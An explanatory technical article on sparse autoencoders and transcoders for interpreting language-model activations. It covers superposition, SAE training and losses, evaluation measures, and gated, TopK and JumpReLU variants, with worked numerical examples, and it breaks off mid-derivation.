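# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders: finding interpretable features in transformer activations

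## Neurons, features and superposition

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a large language model, to make that activity easier to understand. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder takes the list that the model computes at one place, for one word or word fragment, and rebuilds it as a sum of a few components chosen from the thousands or millions it has learned. Many of these components are easy to describe, such as those for Arabic script or DNA sequences. A transcoder also uses a few active components, but it takes the input of one layer of the model and predicts that layer's output. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does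 by the computations inside it. They rest on a hypothesis about how networks store information, which researchers developed after individual neurons proved hard to interpret.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as two additions, where h is the vector at one token position (they leave out a rescaling step):

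h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Neither part overwrites the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it computes weights over the tokens so far and adds in a weighted mixture of what their vectors contain. The MLP layer works on each position separately, and in its classic form it is a network with one hidden layer of neurons:

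MLP(h) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ has one row per neuron, which acts as a detector for a pattern in h. Multiplying the row by h gives a number that is large when h matches that pattern. The bias b₁ shifts the threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero to give the neuron's activation. W₂ has one fixed column per neuron, and the layer's output is the sum of those columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, plus a constant. Newer models use other nonlinear functions and gated variants of this formula, but they still have a hidden layer of neurons.

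Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the individual neurons are special directions in the hidden layer, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents. The residual stream has no such step. If we rotated all its vectors and undid the rotation in the surrounding weights, the model would behave identically, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

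### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious way to interpret an MLP layer is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate a neuron most, and look for what they have in common. This sometimes worked well in older networks. Researchers found neurons in vision models that respond to curves, and neurons in recurrent text models that track quotation marks or the length of a line.

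Other neurons were harder to interpret. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. When such a neuron fires, an analyst learns only that one of those things may be present.

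Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how interpretable neurons are in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One author scored neurons and components learned by a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which was which. The rubric awarded up to 14 points in total for confidence in an interpretation, how well the activating text and the effects on predicted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. The samples covered the full range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem interpretable on their strongest examples but not on weaker ones. The median score was 12 for the autoencoder's components and 0 for the neurons, where 0 means that the rater could not form a guess. One rater, 412 scored intervals and one very small model are limited evidence for the exact figures, but the rater's personal judgment is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

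Automating the explanation of individual neurons did not make it reliable. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The Decoder, a news site, reported that about 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's measure of how much of a neuron's behaviour they accounted for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested these explanations on new inputs and by intervening on the neurons. Even the explanations given the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented.

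Any method that labels components by their top examples can mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bolukbasi and others looked at the inputs that scored highest along random directions in a network's activations. These inputs showed a coherent pattern about as often as the top inputs of real neurons did.

### Features as directions

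If the neuron is the wrong unit, the usual alternative is a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of many neurons or coordinates. The best-known precedent comes from word embeddings, the vectors that older language systems assigned to words. Starting with the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty.

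Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this into a general picture. An input has features, which are properties such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ in activation space and, on a given input, a value fᵢ that is usually zero. The activation is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Under the linear representation hypothesis, activations depend linearly on feature values, but the features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. One reason to expect this linearity is that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can extract a feature stored along a direction in a single step. Extracting a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers.

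The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Restricting the term to properties people understand would exclude useful properties that a network has learned but people have not discovered. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. The linear picture also has exceptions. Barez and colleagues find good support for the claim that some concepts have linear representations, from classifiers that detect a concept along a direction and from experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. But they list counterexamples to the stronger claim that all concepts have linear representations, including features spread over several interacting dimensions.

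### More features than dimensions

The second hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and text has far more than a few thousand properties worth tracking. The hypothesis implies polysemantic neurons, because with more features than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several.

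Overlap has a price. Reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other feature that overlaps with it, and this is called interference. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Place three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, 0.87), w₃ = (−½, −0.87)

The overlap between two arrows is their dot product, the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −½. To read a feature back, take the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow and apply ReLU. With feature values of 0 or 1, this gives:

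| Active features | Activation h | Readouts before ReLU | Readouts after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the readout is exact. With two active, the right features appear at half strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish this case from the one where no features are active.

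How well this scheme works depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features is active on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a squared error of ½, and all three are active with probability p³, which gives an error of 3. The expected error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features an axis each and always read the third as zero, which has an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, the overlapping scheme has an error of about 0.00015, some 66 times smaller than the alternative's 0.01. It remains better until p reaches about 0.46. This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, a single active feature already gives an error of ½, so the expected error for rare features is about 1.5p and dropping the third feature is better.

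Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements through training alone. Their toy networks compressed a vector of artificial features into fewer dimensions, then reconstructed it and applied a ReLU to the output. They trained networks with two dimensions on five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have positive dot products, so an active feature produces small false positive readings for its neighbours, which ReLU alone does not remove. The network also learned a negative bias that pushes these readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Networks without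 the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so a two-dimensional example understates the possible gain. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The main limit is then how many features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition that active features must be far fewer than neurons, and neurons far fewer than features. If k features are active, up to k small overlaps can add up with the same sign. Each overlap shrinks only with the square root of the width, so a plain linear readout needs a width that grows roughly with k². The required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that an exponential number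 of features can therefore fit even when every one must be linearly readable.

### A disputed hypothesis

None of this proves that large language models use superposition, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their findings from toy networks would generalise to real ones. Researchers still disagree in 2026. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence for superposition as ample, while Barez and colleagues insist that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

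Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but these can have other causes. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two features lie on perpendicular axes, one neuron each. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features are not in superposition because their directions are still perpendicular.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity. They trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which four equally likely situations are each followed by a different token, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one situation only, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three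 tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two situations, because its loss is lower.

Testing superposition directly would require counting the features in a trained model and comparing that count with the number of dimensions. Nobody has an independent list of those features, and the methods that produce candidate lists mostly assume that feature directions overlap. A separate challenge comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as sparse autoencoders are.

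### Recovering the directions

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large set, interpreting them becomes an inverse problem. The researcher sees a great many vectors h and wants both the set of directions, the dictionary D, and for each vector a list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, such that

h ≈ Dz

Even with a known dictionary, a single vector gives fewer equations than there are unknown coefficients, so many combinations of directions may add up to it. Sparsity makes recovery feasible because, under suitable conditions, only one of these combinations uses very few directions. Finding that combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it.

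The problem is older than language models. Neuroscientists had proposed that the brain represents what it perceives with only a few signals active at a time, and in 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested the idea on photographs of natural scenes. They used sparse coding, which looks for a dictionary of elements such that any image patch can be rebuilt from a few of them. The elements they found closely resembled the patterns to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond. Signal-processing researchers worked on the same mathematics in parallel. Sparse coding was later applied to language through word embeddings. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that, under a simple model of how text is generated, the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately a sum of one vector per meaning, weighted by how often each occurs. They used sparse coding to separate the meanings.

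A dictionary for images only has to describe the images well, but a dictionary for a transformer's activations is also supposed to recover the directions that the model uses. A good fit does not guarantee this, and Barez and colleagues note that dictionary learning can find interpretable components even where there is no superposition to undo. Classical algorithms are also too slow for the billions of activations that a language model produces, because they search for the best coefficients afresh for every vector.

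## How a sparse autoencoder is built and trained

Instead of doing this search, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes all the coefficients at once by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding a constant and applying a ReLU. Training adjusts the matrix and the dictionary together. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that one encoder shared by all inputs can give worse coefficients than solving for each input separately. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in using a weaker method, because a powerful algorithm might extract features from the activations that the model itself can't extract. An SAE's encoder has the same form as the first half of an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar to the model's own.

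### Choosing a site and collecting activations

The first decision is where in the model to take activations from. The residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier layers, while an attention or MLP output isolates one component. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries that Google trained on three sites in every layer of its Gemma 3 models: the combined outputs of the attention heads, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Bricken and colleagues instead used the activations of the MLP's hidden neurons. The choice of layer matters too. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features but not yet a narrow focus on the next token.

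Each site needs its own SAE, so covering a whole model is expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, explaining that few researchers outside industry could afford to train such a set.

The next step is to run the model on a large amount of text and record the vector at the chosen site for each token. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages and kept the vectors for 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. They shuffled these so that each training batch mixed many passages, and trained on about 8 billion without repeating any. The dataset has to be large because many features are rare. A feature present on one token in a million appears only about 8,000 times in 8 billion tokens.

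Activations also differ in scale between layers, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Doubling the scale of the activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the sum of the coefficients, so a weighting of the two that suits one layer would not suit another. McDougall and colleagues therefore divide the activations from a site by one constant, chosen so that their squared length averages 1, and undo the scaling in the SAE's weights after training. Gao and colleagues subtract from each vector the mean of its entries, then rescale the vector to length 1.

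### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the latents' values, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation with n entries, and f(x) lists the values of M latents, where M is usually several times n or more. Row i of W_enc is used to compute latent i, and column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ that the latent adds to the reconstruction. These columns form the dictionary. Every reconstruction starts from the vector b_dec. Bricken and colleagues also subtract b_dec from x before encoding, so that the encoder works on deviations from a typical activation. The formula still holds, because this subtraction is equivalent to changing b_enc.

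Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, encourages sparsity, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways.

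The sparsity penalty is needed because a wide autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without learning any structure in them. For example, it can use two latents for each of the n coordinates, one for positive values and one for negative values. These 2n latents reproduce every activation exactly but only restate its coordinates.

### One forward pass by hand

In this example, a sparse autoencoder with four latents receives the two-dimensional activation x = (1.5, 2). Each encoder row equals its latent's decoder direction, every entry of b_enc is −0.5, b_dec is zero and λ is 0.1.

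| Latent | Direction dᵢ | dᵢ · x | After adding the bias | Value fᵢ after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.5 | −3 | 0 |

The decoder adds up the active directions:

x̂ = 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

The error x − x̂ is (−0.7, 0.4), with a squared length of 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. The penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, so the loss is 0.95.

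The activation is exactly 2.5 times latent 2's direction. Latent 1 is active only because its direction overlaps with latent 2's, the interference described earlier. The gradient of the loss is 1.5 with respect to f₁ and 0.3 with respect to f₂, so an update reduces latent 1 more than latent 2. Training can remove the interference by tilting the encoder rows away from the decoder directions. With rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) for latents 1 and 2, their negatives for latents 3 and 4, and no biases, only latent 2 is active, at 2.5. The reconstruction is exact and the loss falls to 0.25.

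Bricken and colleagues found such tilting in their trained SAEs, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that were further apart, so they gave the encoder and decoder separate weights. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, instead used one matrix for both. Sharing the matrix halved the memory needed and did no harm on the residual stream, but separate matrices kept more latents in use on MLP activations.

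The example also shows how the penalty can affect which dictionary the autoencoder learns. Four latents along the coordinate axes would rebuild x equally well, with values of 1.5 and 2, but their penalty would be 0.35 instead of 0.25. If many activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), the loss is lower for a dictionary that contains that direction.

This comparison is fair only if all the directions have the same length. Suppose latent 2's direction doubles to (1.2, 1.6) and its value halves to 1.25. The reconstruction stays the same, but the penalty drops from 0.25 to 0.125. Repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero without making anything sparser. Cunningham and colleagues therefore fix each direction (a column of the decoder) at length 1, as do Bricken and colleagues. Resetting the lengths after every update worked, but Bricken and colleagues got a slightly lower loss by also removing,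 before each update, the part of the gradient that would only change a direction's length. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, instead leaves the lengths free and multiplies each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its direction.

Training repeats these steps on many batches. Bricken and colleagues ran a million updates with 8,192 activations each, and occasionally reset latents that had stopped activating.

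### The standard measures

L0, one of three numbers researchers usually use to describe a trained SAE, is the average number of latents active on a token. It counts barely active and strongly active latents equally, and because it is an average, it hides differences between tokens. No L0 is obviously correct. When Cunningham and colleagues varied λ, accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition. The choice of L0 still matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known directions, in which an SAE recovered 98.4% of the directions when it kept 20 latents active on each input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50 active.

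The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction error. It is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by that of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. Errors of the same size count equally, regardless of how much they affect the model's output. In Gemma Scope 2, FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but SAEs on the residual stream damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs at the other two sites. One likely reason is that an error in a component's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

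The third measure is how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47 per token, which means the reconstruction discarded a lot of information.

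Some studies compare the rise in loss with the rise caused by deleting the component. By this measure, the main SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributes, and their widest dictionary recovered 94.5%. These percentages look better than they should because deleting a whole layer is such a drastic baseline. They noted that a new transformer trained with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high figures. The raw rise in loss is also an average over text, and a low value does not prove that the later layers compute the same thing as before.

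All three numbers can be good even when the latents do not correspond to anything the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports similar reconstruction measures for SAEs trained on randomly initialized transformers and SAEs trained on trained transformers. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

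### The founding experiments

Testing directly whether an SAE recovers the true directions requires data in which those directions are known. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, ran such a test in December 2022 for their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about five of them. After training an SAE on these activations, they measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest decoder column, then averaged the results.

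This very simple network recovered the true directions almost completely over nearly a tenfold range of penalty coefficients, and with dictionaries between one and eight times the true number of directions. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data well but missed the true directions. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) confirms the result on artificial data and mentions two further replications.

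The three researchers also trained SAEs on real activations from a transformer with 31 million parameters, but there they could not compare the latents with known features. They looked instead for signs that had accompanied good recovery on the artificial data, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The patterns differed too much for them to draw a conclusion, and Sharkey later suspected that they had not trained the SAEs for long enough.

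Random directions may also have made the artificial task too easy. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the activations of small neural networks instead of vectors they assembled themselves. The SAEs learned combinations of the true features, regardless of the learning rate or penalty. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider the usual artificial tests too small and unrealistic to be meaningful, and offer a larger benchmark with correlated, hierarchical features.

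Cunningham and colleagues, in a project that Sharkey supervised, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Each SAE trained on 5 to 50 million activations in under an hour on one graphics processor. To score a latent's interpretability, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples. A second language model then predicted the latent's activations from the description, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The latents scored higher on average than single coordinates, random directions, and the components found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

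Many individual descriptions also scored poorly, despite the average. Among the descriptions of the first five latents in one dictionary, one about the letter W scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and one about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11.

Cunningham and colleagues also found causal evidence. They gave the model sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the next word should be the name of the other person in the story. They then set a few latents to the values those latents had when the story named someone else. This moved the prediction towards the new name, and it took fewer changes than with principal components. Results on MLP layers were worse, because many latents never activated.

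Bricken and colleagues published their study a few weeks later, in October 2023. They used a much simpler model, the one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons described earlier, but far more data. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they analysed one with 4,096 in detail. Of those 4,096 latents, 168 never activated on 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million.

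The most thorough case study in "Towards Monosemanticity" is of a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but accounted for 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. The share was 98% when the latent was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active, so weak activations are a poor sign that Arabic is present. The latent also missed some Arabic tokens, including the prefix "al-", for which the dictionary had another latent.

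Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding it at its maximum value made the model's output match the interpretation. These effects are good evidence that the latent reflects something the model uses, because the SAE was trained only on the MLP's activations, not on what the model did with them. No single neuron played the same role. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and an SAE trained on its activations had a latent whose activity correlated with the first latent's at 0.91.

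Bricken and colleagues made similar cases for latents that respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They chose all four latents because they are easy to check automatically from the characters in the text. These latents show that an SAE can find specific, causally relevant directions, but they are not a representative sample. In wider dictionaries, some of them split into several narrower latents, an effect known as feature splitting.

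### Training on the model's predictions

Standard training has no information about which parts of an activation matter to the model. A large but unimportant component adds more to the squared error than a small one that changes the prediction, so an SAE may devote latents to the wrong things. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed to train on the effect instead. At each step they insert the reconstruction into the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and run the remaining layers. The loss is then

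L = KL(ŷ, y) + sparsity penalty

where y is the model's original probability distribution over next tokens and ŷ is its distribution with the reconstruction inserted. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.

This loss leaves a loophole. The reconstruction might produce the right prediction by a route through the later layers that the model does not normally use. As a safeguard, Braun and colleagues tried a version that also penalises differences between the original and altered activations in all later layers. They compared three SAEs with similar effects on the loss, all at layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

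| Trained to match | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on predictions alone cut the number of active latents by more than half. It also confirmed the worry about the loophole, because activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with standard training. The version with the safeguard kept most of the gain in sparsity and largely avoided this problem. Braun and colleagues concluded that standard SAEs use capacity on features that matter little to the model's predictions.

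End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training, and the difference can be much larger in practice. Standard training can stop running the model at the chosen layer, shuffle the stored activations and reuse them for many SAEs, while end-to-end training can do none of this. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, end-to-end training could need up to 48 times as much computation to run the model.

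Karvonen instead trains on squared error as usual and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run. This removed 20–50% of the rise in the model's loss. On Gemma 2 2B, the short phase matched or beat full end-to-end training when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active per token, but not when only 20 were. Several other small corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. This suggests that one easily corrected error causes much of the gap, and it weakens the conclusion that standard training learns the wrong latents.

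In Karvonen's tests, the short phase reduced the rise in loss and improved ReLU SAEs at tasks such as isolating individual concepts, but it made them worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

Gemma Scope 2 uses the short phase for a few selected dictionaries, with the loss

L = (MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE / KL

MSE, the squared reconstruction error, can be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL term, so a fixed weight that worked for one layer could fail for another. The factor α scales the KL term to the same size as the MSE. The training program recalculates α for every batch and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The setting β determines the relative weight of the two terms. When β is 0, the loss is ordinary reconstruction error, and when β is 1, both terms count equally, as in Karvonen's version.

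## Ways of enforcing sparsity, and why the early ones were dropped

The L1 penalty in the basic SAE turns most latents off, as intended, but also makes the active ones too small. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers replaced it with methods that limit how many latents are active without penalizing large values.

### Shrinkage under the L1 penalty

Suppose that an activation contains an amount a of one latent's direction, and that no other latent is involved. If the latent takes the value f, its share of the loss is

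(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = a − λ/2

With λ = 0.2, the SAE therefore records a true value of 1 as 0.9, and any true value below 0.1 as zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves the same formula for any dictionary whose directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The effect also appears in the earlier example with four latents, where λ was 0.1 and the exact reconstruction, with latent 2 at 2.5, had a loss of 0.25. Lowering latent 2 to 2.45 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but reduces the loss to 0.2475.

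This effect is called shrinkage. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose proportionally more. With λ = 0.2, a latent with a true value of 1 loses a tenth of it, and one with a true value of 0.2 loses half. Making the SAE sparser also worsens shrinkage, because it requires raising λ.

In 2024 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that scaling the values back up after training with the penalty was not enough to fix the problem. The penalty also affects the encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling does not correct.

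### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced the problem to the encoder's two jobs. It decides which latents are active, which requires some pressure towards sparsity, and it estimates how large they are, which the same pressure distorts. Their gated SAE gives each job its own formula:

π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f = 1[π > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The term 1[π > 0] has a one for each latent whose entry in π is positive and a zero for every other latent. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the gate either leaves a latent's value unchanged or sets it to zero.

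A gate that jumps from zero to one has no useful gradient, so the penalty can't act on the gate itself. It acts on the positive entries of π instead:

L = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ · sum(ReLU(π)) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error, with no penalty on the values in f. The third term requires the positive entries of π to give a good reconstruction on their own. Without it, nothing would train the gate to open for the latents needed for reconstruction. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken values in π do not affect the dictionary.

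Each row of W_mag is a rescaled copy of the matching row of W_gate, so a gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than a basic one. Each training update takes about 50% more computation because the decoder runs twice.

The researchers compared gated and basic SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They made the basic SAEs' dictionaries 50% larger so that both kinds used the same amount of computation. The gated SAEs preserved more of the model's performance at any given L0, and in typical settings they needed about half as many active latents for a similar result. Their reconstructions had the right length on average, while those of the basic SAEs were too short.

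To compare interpretability, raters scored 342 latents as interpretable (2), possibly interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which type of SAE each came from. Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Removing shrinkage clearly improved reconstruction, but this study did not establish that it made the latents easier to understand.

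Because the weights are shared, both formulas depend on the same weighted sum of the input, and the gate is open exactly when this sum exceeds some cutoff. A gated SAE with shared weights is therefore equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a separate threshold for each latent. Later designs train this kind of encoder directly.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK drops the penalty altogether. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

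f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The researcher chooses L0 directly by setting k, instead of trying different values of λ until L0 is right. TopK doesn't penalize the latents' values, so it doesn't shrink them. In the four-latent example, the dot products with the activation were 1.5, 2.5, −1.5 and −2.5. TopK with k = 1 keeps only latent 2, at its full value of 2.5, and the reconstruction is exact. The basic SAE had to tilt its encoder rows to remove the interference from latent 1, but TopK sets latent 1 to zero because its dot product is smaller than latent 2's.

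Gao and colleagues used TopK for their GPT-4 dictionaries. In their comparison of SAEs with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 design at the same L0, and about as well as gated SAEs. Its advantage over L1 grew with the size of the dictionary. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests TopK and L1 training on artificial data with known features. With about four latents active, L1 training recovered an average of 77% of the 22 features that the toy model represented well, while TopK recovered all of them in each of three runs.

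The weakness of TopK is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens probably involve more features than others. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced in 2024, shares the allowance across a batch. For b tokens it keeps the b × k largest values, wherever they occur. This example has two tokens and k = 2:

| | Latent values | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
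|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Token B | 2, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 2, 0.3 | 2 |

TopK can discard a value of 3 on one token and keep a value of 0.3 on another. BatchTopK avoids this, but it makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch. This dependence makes no sense when analysing a single sentence, so after training, researchers replace selection across the batch with one fixed threshold for all latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Compared with JumpReLU, the other main design, its effect on the model's loss was sometimes better and sometimes worse on Gemma 2 2B.

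### JumpReLU and a penalty on the count

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold θ for each latent. If z is the value that the encoder computes before the threshold, then

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

An ordinary ReLU with a negative bias also removes weak signals, but it subtracts the bias from the strong ones as well. JumpReLU leaves any value above the threshold unchanged. The loss penalizes the number of active latents instead of their sum:

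L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

For a single latent, the best f is now either a, with a loss of λ, or 0, with a loss of a². The latent should therefore equal a when a is greater than √λ, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, the cutoff is about 0.45, and a true value of 1 stays at 1.

Researchers avoided this penalty at first because the count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The usual solution is a straight-through estimator, which computes the SAE's output with the real jump but calculates gradients as if the jump were a gradual slope. Suppose that the slope covers a window of width ε centred on the threshold. As θ rises past z, the count falls by 1 and the latent's output falls from about θ to 0. Spread over the window, these drops have the slopes

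count: −1/ε, output: −θ/ε, when z is within ε/2 of θ

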